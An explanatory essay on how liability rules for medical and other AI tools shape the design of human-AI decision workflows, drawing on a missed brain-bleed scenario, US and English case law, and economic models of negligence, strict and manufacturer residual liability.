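# How liability rules shape the design of human-AI decision workflows

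## Liability rules and the parts of a workflow they can change

Liability law determines who pays when one party's conduct or product injures another. It covers decisions people make with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), as it does surgery and driving. An organisation that expects to pay for injuries takes that into account when it designs its decision workflow, so liability law has an effect long before any lawsuit. A decision workflow is the ordered steps by which an AI output and a human judgement become an action, including review, override, escalation and record-keeping. The developer is the company that makes the AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or a fleet operator. The reviewer is the person who can accept, change or reject the output before it takes effect.

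### A missed bleed

A patient arrives at a hospital with signs of a stroke. A drug called t-PA can dissolve the clots that cause many strokes, but it is dangerous if the brain is bleeding, so doctors order a CT scan first. An AI tool flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist sees no bleeding and reports none. The patient receives t-PA, the missed haemorrhage worsens, and the brain damage is permanent.

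Researchers at Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall used this invented case in an experiment with mock jurors, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The detail about t-PA comes from AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In hindsight the radiologist should have heeded the flag, but that is much less obvious on the day. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* compares software with residents (doctors still in specialist training) on real emergency scans. The residents missed 12 bleeds, and the software caught six of them. It also flagged 101 scans that showed no bleed, mistaking thickened membranes, calcium deposits and ordinary blood vessels for blood, which is about 17 false alarms for every missed bleed it caught. A radiologist will therefore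 eventually miss a bleed by dismissing every flag, or report many that aren't there by accepting every flag.

Several parties might pay the patient. The radiologist might, usually through a malpractice insurer. The hospital might through vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for wrongs its employees commit at work. It might also have to pay for its own carelessness in choosing the tool or staffing the department. The developer might pay if something about the tool contributed to the injury. If the legislature has set up a public fund for such injuries, the fund might pay without a lawsuit.

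In most US states healthcare providers remain liable when they use an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, who was interviewed for *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has issued a brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for laws that protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite proper use. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) adds that the AMA would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. These measures probably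 would not help the radiologist in the head-scan case, who was wrong when the AI was right.

### What the patient has to prove

Most injury claims against professionals are claims in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to establish four things, each as more likely than not:

- Duty. The defendant owed the claimant care. A radiologist plainly owes it to the patient whose scan is on the screen.
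- Breach. The defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, meaning the conduct expected of a reasonably competent professional. Would a competent radiologist have seen this bleed, or looked again after the flag?
- Causation. The breach led to the injury. Here the patient argues that a correct report would have stopped the t-PA, and the defence answers that the bleed would have done much of the damage anyway.
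- Damage. The claimant suffered an actual injury. A missed bleed that heals by itself gives the patient little to sue for.

The AI mainly complicates proof of breach. Mello and Guha (2024) point out in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that a patient suing a physician must show that the decision to follow or depart from the model's prediction was unreasonable. Models often work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, so it is hard to prove that a doctor should have known how far to trust the output for a particular patient.

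Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove breach. The claimant must still prove causation and damage, but if they do, the defendant is liable even after taking every possible precaution.

Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product. The defect may be in the manufacture of one unit, in the design common to all units, or in missing warnings and instructions. Lawyers usually class product liability as strict liability, but Mello and Guha note that most US states require the claimant to show a reasonable, safer alternative design and a foreseeable injury, which brings back much of the argument about whether the company took reasonable care. Courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product.

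Enterprise liability falls on the organisation that runs an activity instead of on the individuals within it. Versions differ on whether the claimant must show fault. Under any of them, the head-scan patient would sue the hospital, and the hospital would have to sort out internally whether the radiologist or the alert system was more to blame.

Under no-fault compensation, a fund or insurer pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless, usually in exchange for limits on lawsuits. The patient would still have to show that the scheme covers that kind of injury.

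### The design choices within reach

These rules put pressure on different parties, and each party controls different parts of the workflow. The table lists the main choices, using a tool that looks for brain bleeds as an example.

| Design choice | In the head-scan workflow | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A radiologist reads every scan, only the flagged ones, or none | Deployer |
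| Order of review | The radiologist reads before seeing the AI output, after it, or both | Deployer |
| Alert threshold | How suspicious a scan must look before the tool flags it | Developer, sometimes with the deployer |
| Scope of use | Suspected strokes only, or every head scan | Developer and deployer |
| Escalation | A disagreement goes to a second radiologist, or nowhere | Deployer |
| Explanation | The tool outlines the suspected bleed, or only marks the scan abnormal | Developer |
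| Logs | The system stores the flag, each reading and the reason for an override, or only the final report | Developer and deployer |
| Warnings | The developer discloses error rates and known weak spots | Developer |
| Release | The developer sells the tool at all, and the hospital buys it | Developer and deployer |

Some seemingly technical details of a workflow can affect liability, such as the order of review. Mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than toward one who had read it only afterwards.

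Liability rules can also change default settings. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, which the law firm Hogan Lovells summarised in *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), a doctor used an electronic records system to order continuous monitoring of a patient's blood oxygen. She meant it to begin that afternoon, but because she picked "once" and "daily" from the drop-down menus, the system applied a default start time of 10 a.m. the next day. The hospital had configured that default, and the final approval screen displayed it correctly. Mello and Guha report that the court nonetheless upheld the plaintiffs' claim that the software had a defective user interface. So a confirmation screen that a busy doctor clicks through may not protect the company that built it from liability.

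The alert threshold is harder to get right, because a change that protects one party can weaken another party's work. A developer that fears liability for missed bleeds has reason to set the threshold low, which gives radiologists more false alarms. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists. Of these, 12 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, 22 thought the extra time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits, and two trusted the AI when it contradicted their own first impression. The survey cannot establish that false alarms caused the distrust. If they did, a low threshold would weaken the radiologists' check on the tool's errors, while the developer could still defend itself by pointing to the flag the tool raised.

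### Five routes from a rule to a design

A liability rule affects thresholds and reading order indirectly, by influencing the people who choose them. It influences them through expected damages, contract terms, insurance conditions, and the wish to create or avoid evidence. It can also lead them to withdraw from the activity.

Expected damages are the size of a possible payment multiplied by its probability. Suppose a second reading costs a hospital $15 a scan and prevents one $2 million injury in every 100,000 scans. If the hospital would have to compensate every injured patient in full, the reading saves it $20 a scan in damages and is worth adding. If only half of those patients would be compensated, the saving drops to $10 and the hospital does without it, although the reading would prevent just as many injuries. Mello and Guha include the probability of payment in their framework for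 hospitals assessing an AI tool. The framework covers how likely errors are, how likely someone is to catch them in time, how bad the harm would be otherwise, and how likely the injured patient would be to win compensation. The last factor has nothing to do with safety, but anyone trying to limit liability would count it.

Contracts can set who will bear a loss before anyone is hurt. One party may promise to cover another's legal losses, which is called an indemnity, and a licence can divide the work in a way that later determines which duties each party owed the patient. The Alabama Supreme Court considered such a licence in 2023, in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went for heart screening after his father died of a congenital heart defect. Clinic staff ran the tests, and HeartWise, the developer, entered the measurements into its software, which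 returned a report with his heart ultrasound in the "normal" range. Within weeks, he died of an undetected heart condition. The licence stated that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the negligence claim against HeartWise failed.

The court relied on both that clause and the complaint, in which the family accused HeartWise of misreading tests and failing to diagnose, when those jobs belonged to the doctors. Press accounts tend to overstate the clause's role by crediting it alone. The family had not alleged that HeartWise entered data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols, and had no evidence of either. Their own cardiologist blamed the clinic for putting so young a man through a programme designed for people in their fifties. The court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over how it had advertised the screening and, on procedural grounds,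 reinstated the negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors. A developer would still learn from the opinion to keep a doctor at the end of the workflow, have the software report results without diagnosing, and be careful about advertising promises.

Insurers can also limit how a business uses AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI from commercial liability policies. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover, another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a company's products and completed work. A growing number of insurers have filed with state regulators to use these clauses, though as of July 2026 nobody knew how widely they would use them. A business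 that loses this cover must buy a separate policy, carry the risk itself or keep generative AI away from tasks where it could hurt someone. Obtaining cover can also make a more autonomous design possible. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, which Anderson sees as a possible sign that technology companies will accept a share of the liability.

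The wish to control evidence may be the least visible of these influences. A missed bleed has always left a scan and a report, but with an AI tool it can also leave a record that the tool flagged the bleed and the radiologist overruled it. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that missing something the AI caught could leave a radiologist worse off than missing it with no AI in use. One response is to build a better record by logging the radiologist's independent reading, requiring a reason for each override, and keeping the tool's false-alarm rate on file. Another is to avoid the awkward record by storing fewer flags or never disagreeing with one. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), Michael Bernstein of Brown, who led the mock-jury research, worries about a version of this second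 response, in which doctors order follow-up scans mainly to protect themselves, adding expense and making patients anxious.

Finally, a developer may decline to sell a tool for strokes, or a hospital may decline to buy it, and then changing the workflow makes no difference. Anderson told Tanner that health systems are "deeply concerned" about high-risk uses of AI agents, which plan and take actions with little human input at each step. They may be concerned without refusing to use agents, though, and it is very hard to count the tools that have stayed off the market for fear of lawsuits. But older decision-support software has prevented injuries and malpractice claims, and Mello and Guha suggest that failing to adopt newer tools could come to look harmful too.

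### How little the courts have decided

Few AI injury cases have produced judgments. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions that dealt with physical injury from AI or other software, inside and outside healthcare. Most of the cases they describe involve ordinary software. Some claims concern programs that manage care or resources, as in *Lowe*. Others concern software that a physician consults about a patient, as in *Sampson*, or software inside a device, such as an infusion pump that delivered a lethal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed it incorrectly. Courts appear not to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a drop-down menu could also apply to a neural network. Claimants do badly when they can show that the software failed but not how or why, and the cause is hard to prove when even a model's developer may not be able to explain how it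 works.

The count dates from early 2024, and litigation has grown since. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that the chatbot company Character.AI settled claims against it and that Florida sued OpenAI. But a settlement does not decide what the law required, and a pending suit has not yet done so. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, sees courts around the country concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. In radiology, the field of the head-scan case, experts told Bettelheim in November 2026 that there were still few established precedents. Most malpractice claims settle out of public view, and those that go to court take years. Much of what anyone can say about liability and workflow design therefore rests on economic models, experiments with hypothetical cases, and the record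 of older technologies such as vaccines and cars.

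## An economic model of who pays and who takes precautions

Economists who study accident law usually judge a liability rule by whether it leads people to take the precautions that minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. By this standard, some injuries are not worth preventing. A hospital could have five radiologists read every head scan, but the fifth would cost far more than the harm prevented by finding a few more bleeds. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, also counts the benefits of the activity itself, and sets aside legal costs, attitudes to risk and fairness to keep the comparison simple.

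### The Hand formula

The best-known version of this comparison comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug readjusted its lines, which soon gave way, and it drifted with five other barges into a tanker whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat. But the bargee, the attendant who should have been on board, had left the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank.

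In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether a barge owner seeking compensation had been careless to leave the barge unattended. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Lawyers call this the Hand formula, and economists read it as a definition of reasonable care.

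Hand put no figures into his formula. He reasoned that it was fair to require a bargee on board during working hours because the harbour was crowded, the January days were short and wartime traffic kept crews moving barges. The owner recovered in full for the collision, because the men on the lines would have ignored any protest from the bargee, but bore a third of the loss from the sinking, which a bargee could have prevented by calling for help. A court could divide the harm from an unsupervised AI tool in the same way, separating what a reviewer would have prevented from what would have happened anyway.

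### Two precautions in different hands

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to look for brain bleeds, and ten bleeds a year still go unnoticed, each costing the patient $500,000. The hospital could add a second human read for $300,000 a year, which would prevent four of the ten misses. The developer could retrain the model for $800,000 a year, which would prevent six. Doing both would prevent only seven, because the two precautions would catch three of the same bleeds.

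| Precautions | Missed bleeds | Injury losses | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | $5.0m | $0 | $5.0m |
| Second read | 6 | $3.0m | $0.3m | $3.3m |
| Retraining | 4 | $2.0m | $0.8m | $2.8m |
| Both | 3 | $1.5m | $1.1m | $2.6m |

Both precautions are worth taking, though the second read only narrowly. Once the developer has retrained the model, the read prevents one more miss, which saves $0.5 million at a cost of $0.3 million. If the read cost $0.6 million, it would be worth adding to the old model, where it saves $2.0 million, but not to the retrained one. A court applying the Hand formula to the hospital therefore has to know whether the developer has retrained the model.

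Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of the economic approach to accident law, wanted to spare courts much of the work of weighing precautions. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) contrasts the Hand formula with a test based on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Under this test, the court identifies the party best placed to decide which precautions are worth taking, puts the loss on that party, and leaves the decision to it.

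This test fits the head-scan example poorly. The second read costs $75,000 for each miss it prevents and retraining costs about $133,000, so the hospital looks like the cheapest cost avoider. But the total cost is $3.3 million if the hospital alone is liable, compared with $2.8 million if the developer alone is. The test works best when one party controls nearly everything that matters, which neither the hospital nor the developer does here.

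The next table shows what each party would do under each of eight rules, assuming that the parties cannot bargain, that every injured patient collects damages, and that a court treats the second read and the retraining as the reasonable standard.

| Rule | Second read? | Retraining? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | No | No | $5.0m |
| Hospital strictly liable | Yes | No | $3.3m |
| Developer strictly liable | No | Yes | $2.8m |
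| Each pays half of every loss | One or the other, never both | | $3.3m or $2.8m |
| Each liable only for its own negligence | Yes | Yes | $2.6m |
| Hospital liable if negligent, developer for the rest | Yes | Yes | $2.6m |
| Developer liable if negligent, hospital for the rest | Yes | Yes | $2.6m |
| Each pays the whole of every loss | Yes | Yes | $2.6m |

No split of the loss gives both the hospital and the developer enough reason to take their precautions, because the minimum shares they would have to bear add up to more than 100%. Once the developer has retrained, the read prevents one $500,000 loss, so the hospital will pay $300,000 for it only if it bears at least 60% of losses. Once the hospital has added the read, retraining prevents $1.5 million of losses, so the developer will retrain only if it bears at least 53%.

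Negligence avoids this problem because each party that skips its own precaution pays for all the resulting harm. A hospital that skips the read pays at least $0.5 million to save $0.3 million. The last rule in the table has the same effect by charging twice for every injury, which would overcompensate patients unless half the money went to someone else.

The negligence rules depend on the court getting the standard right. A court can probably find out whether a second radiologist read the scan, but it will have much more trouble determining whether a company should have retrained a model, on what data, and how much better the result would have been. As with the $15 reading in the previous section, the hospital will also skip the precaution if too few patients can prove their case. Here, that means fewer than three in five of the patients the precaution would have saved.

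### Care and activity

With both precautions in place, patients still suffer three missed bleeds and $1.5 million of losses a year. If the tool handles 30,000 scans a year, the losses average $50 a scan. When each party is liable only for negligence, neither pays for these losses.

Shavell distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Under a negligence rule, a driver who meets the standard of care does not have to pay for the pedestrians he injures. He therefore drives carefully, but he drives too much because he has no reason to consider the risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to make a trip. If he is strictly liable, he pays for every injury, so he drives only when the trip is worth the risk.

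For a hospital, the activity level is largely the scope of use in the previous section's table. Under negligence, a hospital might extend the tool from suspected strokes to every patient with a headache, even where the benefit is less than the $50 of expected harm. A court would ask whether the staff handled a given scan properly, but would be unlikely to ask whether the hospital should have used the tool on fewer scans. Under strict liability, the hospital would pay for the losses, so it would have a reason not to use the tool where the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

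Under strict liability, it is victims who have no reason to cut back on activities that expose them to harm, since they are always compensated as long as they were careful. In Shavell's example, pedestrians walk too much. He proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can get both activity levels right, because the injurer and the victim would each have to bear the full loss. Patients don't choose to have strokes, so in medicine the injurer's activity is usually the bigger concern. On the road, it is less clear whose activity matters more.

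### Why a contract could make the rule irrelevant, and why it often won't

So far we have assumed that the hospital and the developer cannot bargain. If they can bargain at little cost, they will end up with both precautions whichever of them is liable. Suppose the developer alone pays for injuries. It retrains the model and then finds that a second read would save it another $0.5 million. It can offer the hospital $0.4 million to add the read, which leaves both $0.1 million better off. If the hospital alone is liable, it can pay the developer $1 million to retrain the model and avoid $1.5 million in damages. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument famous in 1960. By his reasoning, the liability rule affects how money is divided between the hospital and the developer but has no effect on the workflow.

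The bargain leaves out the patients. If nobody is liable, the people who would have to pay for the second read are future stroke patients, who don't know they will have a stroke. Patients do have some choice of hospital, and Shavell considers what customers need to know for their choices to make sellers take proper care. His example is food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know the risk at each restaurant, the dangerous ones lose business, so restaurants take proper care even if they are never liable. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant cannot charge more for cleaning its kitchen, so none of them cleans.

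Strict liability solves this problem whatever diners believe about the risk, because the price of a meal then includes the expected cost of poisoning. Shavell limits this result to injuries that money can fully compensate. People who underestimate their chance of dying will still take too many risks, and the same is probably true of people who underestimate their chance of permanent brain damage. A patient in an ambulance also knows much less about the risk than a diner does. Few patients could name the AI tool the hospital uses, let alone its error rate.

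Bargains between the companies can also fail, often because one can't see what the other is doing. A developer that pays for a second read sees a second name on the report but can't tell whether the second radiologist looked properly. A hospital that pays for retraining may not learn for years whether the new model is better on its own patients. It may also not want to pay alone. If the ten missed bleeds were spread over ten hospitals that all had second readers, retraining would cost $0.8 million and be worth $150,000 to each hospital, so each would prefer to let the others pay for it.

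The liable party may not have enough money to pay the damages. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets is strictly liable for every missed bleed. If it doesn't retrain, it owes $5.0 million and loses everything. If it does retrain, it spends $0.8 million, owes $2.0 million and again loses everything. The rule that led to retraining in the table above therefore gives this start-up no financial reason to retrain.

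### Negligent operators pay, and the manufacturer pays the rest

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a general rule they call manufacturer residual liability, developed from one of the rules that induced both precautions. An operator whose negligence caused the accident pays for it, and a victim who was negligent bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective. They propose the rule for robots that a person still supervises, even if only by maintaining them and watching for warnings.

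In their model the expected loss is wzpL/r. Here w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much potential victims expose themselves to it, and L is the size of the loss. The probability term p falls as the operator and the victims take more care, and r is what the manufacturer spends on research. The manufacturer minimises its research spending plus the losses it will have to cover:

r + wzpL/r

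The manufacturer's total cost is lowest when r² = wzpL. If wzpL is 9, with money in millions of dollars, the manufacturer spends $3 million on research and expects $3 million in losses, for a total of $6 million. Spending $2 million on research would raise the total to $6.5 million, and spending $4 million would raise it to $6.25 million. Because the manufacturer bears all the remaining losses, the amount that minimizes its own total is also the best amount for everyone together.

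The main argument for putting the remaining losses on the manufacturer is that courts can judge an operator's precautions better than a manufacturer's safety research. They can tell whether an operator skipped maintenance, used the robot in conditions it was not built for or ignored its alerts, so a negligence standard can cover those failures. But they have little idea how much safety research a manufacturer should have done. Strict liability gives the manufacturer a reason to work that out itself.

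The rule has the activity problem that Shavell identified. Careful operators expect to pay nothing, so they use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues answer that robots can record their own usage, so the manufacturer can charge a fee for each use equal to the expected loss that use adds. In the head-scan example, the fee would be about $50 a scan, and the hospital would stop doing scans whose benefit was less than that. They think operators would find it much harder to pass costs back to manufacturers, because software quality is harder to measure than usage. The fee does nothing about victims who have no dealings with either company, which is one reason Guerra and colleagues call the rule second-best.

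They also expect the rule to change what manufacturers record. The manufacturer escapes liability only by showing that someone else was negligent, so it has reason to fit dash-cams and black boxes to cars and decision logs to surgical robots. Victims are paid either way, so they no longer have to reconstruct what happened inside a complicated machine. But the manufacturer profits from evidence against the operator and loses from evidence that clears him. It could also gain from alerts that a busy operator ignores, like the developer that sets a low alert threshold. The model doesn't allow for this because it assumes that courts set the standard of care at the efficient level.

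Guerra and colleagues prefer their rule, manufacturer residual liability, to Shavell's later proposal for automated cars, in which damages go to the state, because victims who receive nothing have no reason to sue. But they acknowledge that nobody has tried their rule, so its effects are conjecture. They also note that a manufacturer that has gone out of business will not respond to the threat of liability, and they suggest inspections to remove its old robots from use.

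### Liability for a tool that is less accurate for one group

A developer may improve a product even if it will never pay damages itself, because its customers would have to pay them. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, model this for tools that work less well for one group of patients. They start from a 2024 US rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars federally funded healthcare providers from discriminating through their use of decision-support tools. The rule applies to developers only if they are themselves such providers.

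Events in the model happen in this order:

1. An AI firm chooses how accurate its tool will be for an advantaged group, x, and a disadvantaged group, y. The accuracies can be equal or unequal.
2. A physician, who knows both accuracies, decides for each patient whether to use the tool. If she uses it, she sees its recommendation and decides whether to follow it.
3. The patient does well or badly. If the tool is less accurate for group y, and the physician followed a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group, she bears an expected liability cost ℓ.

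Each patient has two possible treatments. The right one is worth b and the wrong one nothing. Before using the AI, the physician thinks the first treatment is right with probability α, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across her cases. Without the tool she picks the likelier treatment, which is worth b times the larger of α and 1 − α on average. With the tool, she gets the right treatment with probability ρ, the tool's accuracy. Using it costs the patient c and earns the physician r, and θ is the weight she gives to her own money and liability. She therefore uses it for a group-y patient when

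ρ_y b − (1 − ρ_y)θℓ − (c − θr) > b × the larger of α and 1 − α.

For a group-x patient the liability term, (1 − ρ_y)θℓ, disappears. In both groups she uses the tool when she is most unsure, with α near one half, and liability narrows the range of group-y cases that qualify. Having used it, she always follows the recommendation, since a tool she meant to ignore would not be worth the cost. Counting the qualifying cases gives the demand for an unequal tool, where β is the size of group y relative to group x:

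d_x = [(2ρ_x − 1)b − 2(c − θr)] / b

d_y = β[(2ρ_y − 1)b − 2(1 − ρ_y)θℓ − 2(c − θr)] / b

If the tool is equally accurate for both groups, the liability term drops out of the second equation as well.

The firm earns a fee f for each use. Reaching accuracy ρ for a group costs it κ(ρ − ½)², and κ is larger for group y, perhaps because there is less data on those patients. Proposition 1 gives the firm's best choice, under conditions that keep both groups worth serving. Below a cutoff level of liability, it sells an unequal tool with

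ρ_x = ½ + f/κ_x and ρ_y = ½ + βf(b + θℓ)/(bκ_y).

Above the cutoff it sells an equal one with

ρ = ½ + (1 + β)f/(κ_x + κ_y).

Accuracy for group y rises with liability ℓ because each avoided error now protects the physician from a possible claim as well as a bad outcome, so improving accuracy increases use of the firm's tool by more than before. The unequal tool still becomes steadily less profitable as ℓ rises, while the profit on an equal tool stays the same, so the firm eventually switches to the equal tool.

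Proposition 2 is about how often group-y patients benefit from the tool. As ℓ rises, use of the tool for them first falls, until ℓ reaches b(κ_y − 4βf)/(4θβf). It then rises until the firm switches designs, after which liability has no further effect. This pattern occurs only when the fee is in a middle range. With a lower fee, use falls all the way to the switch, or the firm stops serving group y. With a higher fee, the firm responds so strongly that use rises from the start.

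The table shows this calculation for b = 1, θ = 1, β = 0.5, κ_x = 1, κ_y = 1.2, f = 0.49 and c − θr = 0.005. Group y is half the size of group x, and accuracy costs 20% more for group y.

| Liability ℓ | Accuracy, group x | Accuracy, group y | AI use, group x | AI use, group y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 97% | 39.8% |
| 0.2245 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 97% | 37.8% |
| 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 97% | 38.3% |
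| 0.35 (after the switch at 0.3496) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 65.8% | 65.8% |

The fall and recovery that Proposition 2 describes are only about two percentage points, and they appear only if the fee lies between about 0.46 and 0.50. The dip is even smaller in Luan and colleagues' own numerical example, where use for group y falls from 37.9% with no liability to 37.8% at its lowest point, then jumps to 57% when the firm switches. In both examples, the switch accounts for almost all of the change in use.

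The dip is shallow because the firm keeps improving the tool. If accuracy for group y stayed at 0.70, use for that group would fall from 39.8% to 19.7% as ℓ rose to 0.34. This fixed-accuracy case may better describe the first years after a rule takes effect, when hospitals are using tools that developers have already built.

The switch also has drawbacks for group x, whose accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.83 and whose use of the tool falls from 97% to 66%. Across all patients, use drops from about 77% to 66%. More use is not always better for the patient, because the physician in this model earns money each time she uses the tool and so sometimes uses it when the patient gains less than it costs him. Luan and colleagues show that, when liability is low and the fee is in a middle range, requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off.

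A physician who openly used AI less often for a protected group would risk a discrimination claim under the same statute. Luan and colleagues therefore expect the difference to appear in behavior that is hard to audit, such as how readily a doctor turns to the tool when a diagnosis is uncertain. A hospital could look for this by logging when clinicians open the tool as well as what it recommends.

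Several of the model's assumptions may make the rule look more effective than it is. The model assumes that equal accuracy removes the liability altogether, though the federal rule doesn't say that it protects anyone. Without that assumption, the large jump might not happen. The model also assumes that the physician knows exactly how accurate the tool is for each group, which few do, and that she bears the cost herself because hospitals pass their exposure on to their staff. The rule was still in force in October 2026, but an executive order had directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. Enforcement may therefore be weak, which would correspond to a low ℓ, at which the firm has little reason to change its design.

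The model also omits some choices that matter in a real workflow. The physician can't ask a colleague instead of the AI, and having the AI never makes her examine patients less carefully. The firm never retrains its tool on new data, so the model omits the possibility that using the tool less for group y would produce less data about that group and make the tool less accurate for it later.

The model's largest omission is malpractice. Doctors in the model face legal risk only when they follow a wrong recommendation, so rejecting a correct one carries no risk. Johns Hopkins Medicine (2023) describes earlier modelling by Dai and colleagues that included the risk of departing from the AI's advice. In that work, doctors overused the tool when they expected it to agree with them. They had reason to avoid it in highly uncertain cases, because they might overrule it and be blamed for the result.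 In the 2026 model, doctors use the tool most in those cases.

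## When the clinician is liable under the standard of care

A doctor using an AI tool can injure a patient by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Malpractice law treats the two mistakes differently, because courts compare the treatment with what competent doctors usually do, whatever the AI recommended. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to prefer certain tools and workflows, even when others would be better for the patient.

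### Eight outcomes for one drug dose

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of a patient with ovarian cancer for whom the standard dose of the drug bevacizumab is 15 mg/kg every three weeks. An AI tool recommends either this dose or 75 mg/kg. The recommendation may be right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor may follow it or give the other dose.

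| AI recommends | Right for the patient? | Doctor | Dose given | Result | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mg | Yes | Follows | 15 mg | Good | No |
| 15 mg | Yes | Rejects | 75 mg | Injury | Yes |
| 15 mg | No | Follows | 15 mg | Injury | No |
| 15 mg | No | Rejects | 75 mg | Good | No |
| 75 mg | Yes | Follows | 75 mg | Good | No |
| 75 mg | Yes | Rejects | 15 mg | Injury | No |
| 75 mg | No | Follows | 75 mg | Injury | Yes |
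| 75 mg | No | Rejects | 15 mg | Good | No |

Whatever the AI recommends, a doctor is never liable for giving the standard dose but is liable whenever the higher dose injures the patient. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues' conclusion that the safest use of medical AI is as "a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". Used that way, AI can still find a guideline quickly or catch a mistake. But a doctor who acts on its advice to depart from usual practice takes a personal risk, even though for some patients that advice is the most useful thing it offers. A hospital worried about lawsuits might even ask the developer to hide recommendations that fall outside the guidelines.

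The incentive would reverse if consulting the AI became part of the standard of care. Two rows of the table would change. A doctor who followed a mistaken recommendation of 75 mg would have a defence, and a doctor who rejected a correct one would be liable. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expect doctors to gain the defence well before they face the liability. One reason is that US courts usually protect doctors who follow a practice that a respectable minority of the profession still accepts, so once the new dose became defensible, doctors could still defend the old one for some time.

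Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that AI was not yet part of the standard of care but might soon be. The change would probably come tool by tool, as guidelines and specialist societies endorsed particular products. A hospital preparing for this would want a record that the doctor had looked at the AI's output, though today that record may only serve as evidence against her.

### Whether a more accurate machine creates a duty to defer

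The legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require doctors in some fields to use diagnostic machines once the machines were demonstrably better than people. That condition is getting easier to meet. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a 2025 Microsoft report in which the company's system MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of case studies correctly, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians.

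Berz nevertheless argues that under English law, a doctor who declines to defer to such a machine is not automatically negligent. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did and that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. The court asks whether her decision was reasonable, and a reasonable decision can turn out to be wrong. A tool that is accurate on average may also work less well for this patient, who may be unlike the people in its training data, or may be no better than this particular doctor. A claimant would have to show that the AI's superiority was decisive in the case at hand, and Berz thinks few could.

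Berz uses a breast cancer example to show how easily doctors over-read a positive result, even from an accurate test. Suppose 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and a test catches 90% of cancers but also flags 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, the test flags nine who have cancer and about 89 who don't. A doctor who doubts any one flag will therefore usually be right.

The comparison with the individual doctor seems weaker. As Berz herself explains, English law holds every doctor, including the less able, to the standard of an ordinary competent one. Although an unusually skilled doctor may have good reason to trust her own reading over the machine's, a poor diagnostician can hardly defend himself by pointing out that doctors vary.

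Berz would recognise a duty to use or follow AI only if a regulator has approved the tool, a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance in England) has endorsed it, the developer has disclosed its data and limits, and the doctor can make clinical sense of the particular output. A doctor who then departs from the tool has to explain why. She could point out that the patient fell outside the group the tool was built for, or had refused its use, but general unease would not be enough. Following the AI can also be negligent. If a tool fails to flag a brain tumour and the doctor stops investigating, an endorsement helps her defence, but less so if she used the tool outside its intended scope or ignored symptoms that suggested a tumour.

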